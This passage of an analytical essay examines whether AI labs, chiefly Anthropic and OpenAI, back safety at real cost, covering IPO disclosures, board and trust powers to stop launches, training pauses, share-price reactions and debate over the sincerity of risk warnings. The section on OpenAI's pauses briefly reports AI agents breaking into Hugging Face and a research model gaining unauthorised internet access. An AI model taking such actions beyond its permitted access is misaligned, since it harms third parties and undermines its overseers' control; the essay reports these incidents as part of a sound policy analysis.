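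The biggest gap is on extinction. Executives and staff kept giving estimates of its probability, but the filing's passage on extinction gives none, even though a one in ten chance that a company's product will kill its customers would normally matter to investors. Hubinger posted his estimate in September, about six weeks before the filing. Companies usually want employees to say as little as possible at that stage, because the law limits how a company can promote its shares outside the prospectus. Anthropic's own notice of the filing contained little more than the exchange, the ticker symbol and disclaimers. Hubinger was speaking for himself, so the company didn't have to stand behind his number.

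### Did Anthropic play down the danger and the cost?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He complains that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He also thinks it plays down how much it would pay for safety. An obvious objection is that lawyers wrote the filing in their usual style.

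The reply explains the wording about the danger well. Shareholders can sue over a missing warning, but people harmed by a product can use its maker's warnings to show that the maker knew about the risk. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic told investors its public statements on AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". California already accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that others have raised concerns, which warned its shareholders without quite admitting that it shares the worry. An executive who wanted to soothe investors would probably have chosen the same words, so we can't tell from the passive voice which motive produced them.

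Legal caution is a worse explanation for playing down the cost of safety. If Anthropic holds back a model and its shares fall, shareholders will complain that it didn't warn them, so a careful lawyer would want the company to disclose that risk prominently and often. If Anthropic played down the risk, it seems more likely that it wanted to reassure people buying its shares.

How quietly it did so is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz's commentary has a section called "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", and the document's cover states that directors must weigh other interests against those of buyers. But he also concluded from the document that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next major training run, without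 waiting for its rivals to do the same. Either the company was more willing to bear a cost than it had led investors to expect, which would support Mowshowitz's complaint, or it changed its mind within weeks.

Better evidence should be available soon. The regulator normally publishes its letters to a company and the company's replies about a month after a share sale. Earlier drafts also become public. If Anthropic's first draft was blunter about extinction or lost revenue, readers will be able to see when the wording changed and perhaps whether the regulator asked for the change.

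### What other labs tell their investors

OpenAI is still private, so it hasn't had to publish a prospectus. For years, though, it warned investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. It also said its mission took precedence over profit. This was blunter than the corresponding parts of Anthropic's S-1. OpenAI wrote the warning for a few wealthy backers whose returns it capped, and since a restructuring in October 2025 its investors have held ordinary shares. A lab that needs to raise hundreds of billions of dollars can't easily tell investors to treat their money as a donation.

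Alphabet and Meta say far less about extreme risks. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet warned that unintended effects of its AI could harm human rights, privacy and employment, leading to lawsuits and damage to its brand. Meta's report for the same year listed harmful content, misinformation, bias, copyright claims and cybersecurity. Neither company discussed extinction, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mills described Anthropic as the first company in modern history to warn of such extreme, existential risks in a listing document.

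Alphabet's gap between public and investor statements is therefore wider than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that Alphabet is hiding more. Companies have to disclose what matters to their shareholders, and Alphabet and Meta still get most of their revenue from advertising. A setback in AI that would ruin Anthropic might hurt Alphabet's results for only a year. Extinction would be equally bad for both companies' shareholders, which suggests that lawyers at the companies that don't mention it either don't take it seriously or see no advantage in raising it.

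### Who could stop a launch

In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at Anthropic can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors therefore have firm legal ground to postpone a launch for safety reasons.

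The same law rarely forces directors to postpone a release. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, informed directors with no personal interest in a decision satisfy their duty if a sensible person could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and before Anthropic went public they needed to own 2% of the company. Since then, $2 million worth of shares has been enough. At the first day's closing price, 2% would have cost about $35 billion, so going public made it much easier to sue, though not to win. A company can also give up its public benefit corporation status, as xAI did in 2024.

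Anthropic's second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of the board. The powers described in the S-1 don't include a direct veto over a model's release. To stop a launch against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to order a halt, or replace those directors with people who would. They would first have to know about the problem, and the process could take longer than the few weeks between training and release.

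The Trust has also had less control of the board in practice than its majority of seats suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described the board in early October, before the share sale changed the voting rules. The Trust controlled four of the seven seats, but one of its four was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he could have outvoted the Trust's three directors if the two other directors sided with him. The trustees could have ended this by filling the vacant seat.

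Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body, and its recent choices fit that description. Its directors in October were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic announced that the Trust's newest trustee is the economist Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. None of them is likely to spot a flaw in a test for deception, but Bernanke's experience of managing a banking panic may make him better than most researchers at resisting angry investors.

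The founders hold the third safeguard, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared the arrangement with the control those two men have over their companies. Outside shareholders can't vote out the founders for being slow. This could matter soon, since The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. But founder control would also protect the founders if they wanted to rush a launch. Investors could also still sell their shares, which would reduce the staff's wealth and make it more expensive to raise new money.

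OpenAI has the strongest formal check on releases. Under its 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI made these commitments to state attorneys general, who can sue to enforce them. The main weakness is that almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the committee's independence depends heavily on a few people.

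Google and Meta have nothing comparable. DeepMind spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure within Google, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that it had failed. At both companies, the founders control most of the votes and management makes the decisions.

No public evidence shows that the Trust, OpenAI's foundation or a public benefit lawsuit has ever stopped a release. The nearest test was OpenAI's board crisis of 2023, when the nonprofit had the legal power to fire Altman but gave way after staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's S-1 describes a separate class of shares for employees, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reports that employees and founders together can overrule the Trust, so Anthropic's staff wouldn't need to threaten to leave. If the trustees tried to block a valuable launch, the deciding votes could belong to people whose wealth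 depends on the share price.

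## Delays, pauses and held-back models, and what they cost

No board or trust has publicly stopped a frontier launch, but executives have held models back. These decisions are useful evidence of caution because, unlike statements about caution, they can cost a lab money. A delay is weaker evidence if the model wasn't finished or the lab had too few chips to serve it, and weaker still if outsiders can't check that the lab slowed down.

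### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style, but published only a small version. The company said people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

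Delaying GPT-2's release cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it had no products to sell. The delay also brought publicity, and critics complained that journalists had seen the model's writing before other researchers could examine it. OpenAI was looking for money in 2019. It set up a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

Outsiders could at least test how much protection the delay gave. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI's staff were evidently thinking about misuse, but the episode shows almost nothing about what they would have given up to prevent it.

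Anthropic may have lost much more by holding back the first version of Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up the race by showing what such a model could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly dominated the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

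The model existed by April 2022, when Anthropic described a working chat assistant in a research paper. Anthropic's reason for holding it back is harder to check, because the company explained the decision publicly only when it was about to sell Claude. It also had other reasons to wait, as it was about a year old and had a small staff and far too little computing power to serve millions of people. Even if Anthropic had launched first, it was an unknown start-up and might not have matched ChatGPT's success.

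If the account is true, Anthropic was in the position of the lab that waits alone in the worked game. It lost customers to a rival that went ahead, and a chatbot race began a few months later anyway. Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so it held back only until other labs had released stronger models.

### Four months of Mythos

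By 2026 Anthropic had far more revenue to lose. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that the company had held back Mythos, its model with strong hacking skills, for four months on safety grounds. He was defending Anthropic's record, and also mentioned that it had turned away firms under Chinese control.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $620 million a week in the first half of the year. If we assume that selling Mythos to everyone would have added 10% to that, the four-month delay cost about $1.1 billion. The real cost could be several times higher, because Fable 5, the version with more guardrails, later sold at double the Opus price.

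Holding back Mythos could also have cost Anthropic close to nothing. Anthropic paid a premium for computing power at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests that it had little to spare. A lab in that position might have to ration a large new model even if it weren't worried about hackers. Customers with early access could check that Mythos was good at finding security holes, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had withheld it from everyone else because it was dangerous or because the company lacked chips.

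The White House also intervened over Mythos, so it is hard to know how much of the delay Anthropic chose. Amodei claims that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

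### OpenAI interrupts its own training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. On August 18, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training when a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

The pause had no obvious effect on OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days later, 56 days after the company's previous main model, which was shorter than the 77-day gap before that. Astra might have come out even sooner without the pause.

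In a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

If the September pause delayed the next launch by its full eleven days, it cost OpenAI about $160 million in sales, at the illustrative rate of $100 million a week. OpenAI also had to pay for any chips it left idle. But a lab that stops research on a future model can still launch models it has finished. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and launched a new one, GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29, during the pause.

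Cancelling a launch would be a more expensive step. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a next-generation model in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The newsletter is a weak source, and the model may have come out later in a safer form.

OpenAI had strong selfish reasons for both pauses. A model that escapes its test environment can damage the company's own computers, and another break-in would have worsened its legal position. The pauses therefore don't show that OpenAI would give up money to protect strangers. But OpenAI was trying to raise billions that autumn, so the pauses are evidence against the more extreme view that a lab short of cash will keep training no matter what happens.

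### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because, by the company's account, nothing had gone wrong. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

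The essay contained two other limits. Anthropic will delay general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

These measures cost Anthropic money at different times. The training delay costs no sales until the day the new model would have launched, and Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale. The hold on releases could cost sales sooner, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9 and, at the summer's pace of one flagship every 26 days, the next would have been due around December 5. The 14-day wait probably costs the least,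 since researchers can keep using the previous model.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of people from its model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only about 2% of the workforce, but they come from the teams that make new models better. Their salaries are the same in either job, but Anthropic gives up the progress they would have made, and nobody outside the company can estimate what that progress is worth.

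### What six weeks might cost

The lost sales are easier to estimate:

1. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.
2. Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 10%. Each week without it then costs about $130 million.
3. Six weeks cost about $0.8 billion.
4. Against a market value of $1.3 trillion, that is 0.06%. The market value is a cautious choice, since the first day's close implied $1.75 trillion.

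The 10% is a guess. At 30% the loss would be $2.3 billion, still under 0.2% of the company's value.

A more pessimistic calculation assumes that all the company's future profits arrive six weeks late. For investors who require a return of 10% a year, that lowers the company's value by about 1.1%, or $14 billion. The shares move by more than that on an ordinary day.

Both calculations leave out what rivals do during the delay, which could matter far more. On Tunguz's figures, six weeks is 40% of the period in which a new model might lead. The main financial risk of the delay was how investors would interpret it. If it convinced them that Anthropic was losing its lead and they marked the company down by 5%, shareholders would lose $65 billion, more than 80 times the estimated lost sales. Investors could equally conclude that only a company with a comfortable lead would offer to wait.

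### How much time the delay buys

The public may gain much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks looking for better training methods, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The new model arrives later than planned but should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, so the company recovers most of the lost progress.

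Amodei called the delay "very substantial" compared with the gaps between competing American labs, which are rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay can be expensive in a close commercial race but make almost no difference to when the technology becomes dangerous. Rivals also kept training during the delay. In the economic models, a pause by one lab achieves little because its rivals continue.

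The forecast's starting point is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, predicted that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, and warned of possible errors in its modelling. It relied on an estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but the evaluators who made that estimate would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure of two to three days suggests that the benefit is small, but the exact number deserves little trust.

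The 14-day wait does better in the same model, although it is a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the rule applies to every new model, but they stay modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

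Even 37 days seems far too short to some critics. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changed the 50 to 85. People who think safety research needs years will agree with him. Lifland views the wait more favourably, partly because it lets a lab practise a technique that a future law could require for longer.

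### What one day's share price can tell

Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher on the day of the announcement. 김 (2026), in the Korean report *"AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등"···앤트로픽, 하루 새 시총 252조원 증가*, attributed the rise to the safety plan, while Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed it to rumours of a breakthrough in encryption.

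The daily changes below come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) and *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The low and the final close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The November 27 price is calculated from the next day's gain.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Change on the day | Nasdaq Composite index |
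|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, first close | $97.17 | 17% above the offer price | |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | | |
| November 27 | about $91.90 | +10.98% | +2.31% |
| November 30, day of the announcement | $106.45 | +15.86% | +1.45% |

An event study is the standard way to measure how investors react to news. It subtracts the part of a share's movement that the whole market explains, then compares the rest with the share's usual daily noise. About 14.4 percentage points of the rise remain unexplained if Anthropic's price normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq index, and about 13 if it normally moves twice as much.

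The method fails at the next step, because nobody knows how much Anthropic's shares usually move in a day. Researchers normally measure this over 100 or more earlier trading days, but Anthropic had only five full days of price changes after its debut. On the last of them, the shares beat the index by 8.7 points with no announcement of a delay.

Other news arrived on the same day. Tangermann reported that the shares had slumped during a sell-off linked to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, and were already recovering. Rumours about encryption had spread over the weekend, and on Monday Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement on the subject. The shares rose about 7% at the open, after Amodei's essay appeared, and by the close the gain had more than doubled. Minute-by-minute prices might separate the essay's effect from that of the Reuters report, but not from that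 of the weekend's rumours.

The jump puts some limit on how much the delay could have hurt the share price. For the delay to have lowered the price by 5%, the other news would have had to raise it by about 20%. That's possible but not very likely, so investors probably didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. But the rise can't show that they rewarded caution. Even with no other news that day, they might have bought the shares because a company that can hold back a model looks far ahead of its rivals.

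### Eleven days after the listing

The announcement came just after the share sale and about a month after the S-1, which Mowshowitz read as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A suspicious reader would say that the company promised investors speed, took their money, and then sought goodwill when it had the least to lose. It had the cash from the sale and a new flagship model on the market, and in Stein's model, a company has less reason to impress investors once it has sold its shares.

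Anthropic also needed the goodwill. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei's essay also asked Congress for new laws, and a company is more persuasive in asking for limits when it has just accepted some.

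The delay may not have changed the company's plans much. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on their later training anyway. A lab that rents extra chips at a premium might also welcome the break.

The charitable explanation is that Anthropic meant what it had been saying for months. In September, before the S-1 became public, Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. A decision about a run due in November must also predate an essay published on the last day of that month. And a company with plenty of cash can be more cautious than it could before, much as airlines with healthy profits had fewer accidents in Rose's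 study. On that view, the share sale made the delay possible, and the timing doesn't reflect an ulterior motive.

Investors had some warning. By the day of the listing, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus also warned that such measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue growth. This may well be the delay that Amodei announced. If so, Anthropic didn't wait until it had investors' money to disclose it, and investors on November 30 were reacting partly to information that was already public. If it was an earlier delay, the company had already slowed down once on its own. Either possibility weakens both the claim that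 Anthropic misled investors and Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

The six-week delay alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it cost little and could have been due to a convenient training schedule. The staff moves are better evidence of sincerity. A gap between training runs might explain lending people to the safety teams for a few weeks, but it wouldn't explain moving senior leaders and dozens of others there indefinitely.

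Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators may be able to find out when the last pretraining run ended and whether the chips for the next one were ready in November.

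## Whether warnings of danger are sincere or a sales pitch

Outside evaluators with enough access could find out whether Anthropic really paused its training, but not whether Dario Amodei means it when he puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%.

Anthropic talks about danger much more than its main competitor, OpenAI, does. In June 2026 the Financial Times analysed what the two companies and their chief executives had published that year. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. Critics explain such warnings in several ways and often conflate the explanations, although each predicts different behaviour.

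### What the critics accuse the labs of

| Accusation | What a lab would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Warn most around launches, and mostly about how capable the model is | It keeps warning after the warnings have cost it customers |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Talk about extinction when the news is about fraud or surveillance | It raises a present harm at its own expense |
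| Warnings lead to rules that shut out rivals | Ask for licences and paperwork that small companies can't afford | It backs rules that exempt small companies |
| Safety branding covers a race | Warn, keep racing and loosen its own promises | It slows down when its rivals don't |

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful. Warning that AI could wipe out civilisation makes it sound that powerful. He accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not".

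Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see the warnings as a sales pitch. It points out that Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, then two months later sold the public Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, at a premium price.

Serazio's own research fits his argument badly, though. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with adverts offering to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction helped sell software, some company would have used them in its adverts by now. The warnings don't seem aimed at investors either, who care more than customers about how big the market could get. OpenAI needed investors at least as badly as Anthropic did, yet it said far less about the danger.

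Warnings can also drive away a lab's customers. In June the American government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and some technologists blamed Anthropic's own talk of danger. Anthropic may not have foreseen the ban, so it is weak evidence of why the company issued the earlier warnings. Its later behaviour is better evidence, because it kept issuing warnings after it knew the risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S-1 named the company's stance on safety as a possible cause of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

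Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings distract people. She complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, that everyone was once again discussing existential risk while armed forces already use AI to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has worried too much about distant catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little about harm from the chatbots people use now.

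Fraud and everyday chatbot errors are better examples to bring against Anthropic than military use, because the company lost government business partly over its refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. AI researchers seem able to worry about extinction and other harms at the same time. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, more than half of respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many also feared extinction. But front pages and congressional hearings have limited room, so warnings about extinction could crowd out other harms even if nobody intended that.

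The regulatory-capture charge often comes from the political right. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states like California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. One of the laws he had in mind was California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires companies to publish their safety protocols only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law would be a poor way to keep out small rivals, because start-ups are exempt and the companies it covers can easily afford to comply.

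Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak for everyone, and there is more evidence of this. OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules while publicly calling for more government involvement, according to *AIs and alignment with human values*. A company that does this gets credit for wanting regulation while avoiding most of it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening.

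*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges against Anthropic by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the Statement. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic's fear could still be sincere, since a company that expects somebody to build the technology anyway can want to build it first. The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, is true, but the signatories' word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its reasons and its chief science officer discussed them with *Time*. The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

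A small episode from September supports the complaint about branding. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That policy sets out when the company would slow down, but its firm promises to delay don't apply while several labs are closely matched. Anthropic's answer would probably have reassured a worried customer more than the policy justifies.

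The list of signatories is impressively broad, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Holly Elmore, who campaigns to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up, both signed, and they could reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe company for opposite reasons. Some signatories also run companies in or near the AI business, such as Verdon's Extropic and Igor Babuschkin's River AI, so their motives are as open to question as Amodei's.

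The Statement also conflicts with the idea that the warnings are hype. Racing to build self-improving AI is reckless only if self-improving AI is dangerous, so the accusation is most damning if Anthropic's warnings are roughly right.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander had called the other three accusations "clearly false" a month earlier, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

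For the experts' views, he relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

In the 2023 survey in the same series, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version of the extinction question asked about future AI advances in general, another about humans failing to control AI, and a third about the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version, with a median of 5%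 and a mean of 16.2%.

On that wording, the typical researcher in 2023 gave a lower figure than Amodei's 10–25%, although a minority gave numbers high enough to bring the average into his range. If over half now say 10% or more, the typical researcher has reached the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough because Amodei's figure covers more kinds of disaster. "Just as concerned" is a slight exaggeration, but a great many people with nothing to sell are clearly very concerned.

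Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. One worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to answer questions about it. Another is that the respondents may not know much about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas in AI safety. This gap could make their estimates too low as easily as too high.

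Alexander also names prominent people without a lab to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Although these people aren't independent of the labs' way of thinking (Christiano and Amodei made up all of OpenAI's safety team in 2017), they have no shares to promote. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

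All this shows that a lab leader could believe the warnings for ordinary reasons, but it can't show why he repeats them. Even if he is right and independent experts agree with him, his commercial interest may lead him to bring up the danger more often than they do.

Alexander's best evidence is the leaders' history. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race and hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), written before OpenAI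 existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

It is therefore very unlikely that either man invented the danger to sell shares. But their long-held beliefs don't explain when they chose to voice them. Altman had been on record since 2015, yet OpenAI said little about risk in early 2026. By September both companies' chief executives were describing alarming scenarios in essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations. Since their beliefs hadn't changed much, the shift may have come from the Hugging Face break-in in July, which gave OpenAI a real reason to be alarmed, or from the approaching share sales.

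Amodei's record also covers only part of what he now believes. He has feared AI since at least 2013, but his wealth depends on a separate belief, that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier.

Alexander's business argument is fairly strong. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people, as one would expect of firms protecting their sales. AI is already unpopular, and a company that calls its own product dangerous invites bans, compulsory tests and lawsuits. But a company that stands out for its caution can still benefit from warnings that hurt the industry as a whole.

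The argument is also directed against the idea of a deliberate plot, but Serazio's account doesn't require one. Journalists repeat frightening quotations, which makes the executives who say them famous, including among investors. This coverage would promote their companies even if every executive were sincere.

### Wanting a rule for selfish reasons

Economists offer another explanation, in which a lab wants regulation out of self-interest and the public also benefits. In the worked game, two labs earn 24 each if both release early and 32 each if a rule makes both wait, so a completely selfish lab would lobby for the rule. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms may have reasons besides public spirit to back such rules, because common limits relieve the pressure on each firm to cut safety.

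A lab that wants relief from the race needs a rule that binds its closest rivals, and it has to accept the same limits itself. A lab that wants protection from competitors prefers a rule that burdens start-ups more than the lab. California's revenue threshold looks much more like a rule of the first kind. The two motives can be hard to tell apart, though, because a rule that slows every lab equally also keeps today's leaders ahead and their prices high.

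Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a company can gain by being the first to commit convincingly to a slower and safer approach, because its competitors should then slow down too. Anthropic predicted nearly the opposite when it justified dropping its promise to pause even if rivals did not, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Which prediction is right depends on whether rivals race mainly because they fear being beaten or would race anyway.

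*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how moral and commercial supporters of a rule can help each other. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition. The Baptists supplied a sincere moral argument that politicians could repeat in public.

An AI lab's safety researchers may want a law because they fear for their lives, while its finance department wants the same law because it would calm investors. Proof that the researchers are sincere doesn't establish the finance department's motives. A better test is whether the lab also supports provisions that would hurt its business. Baptists and bootleggers both favored bans on legal alcohol sales, but Baptists would also have welcomed police raids on illegal stills, while bootleggers would have looked for a principled reason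 to oppose them.

### What words and acts can prove

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

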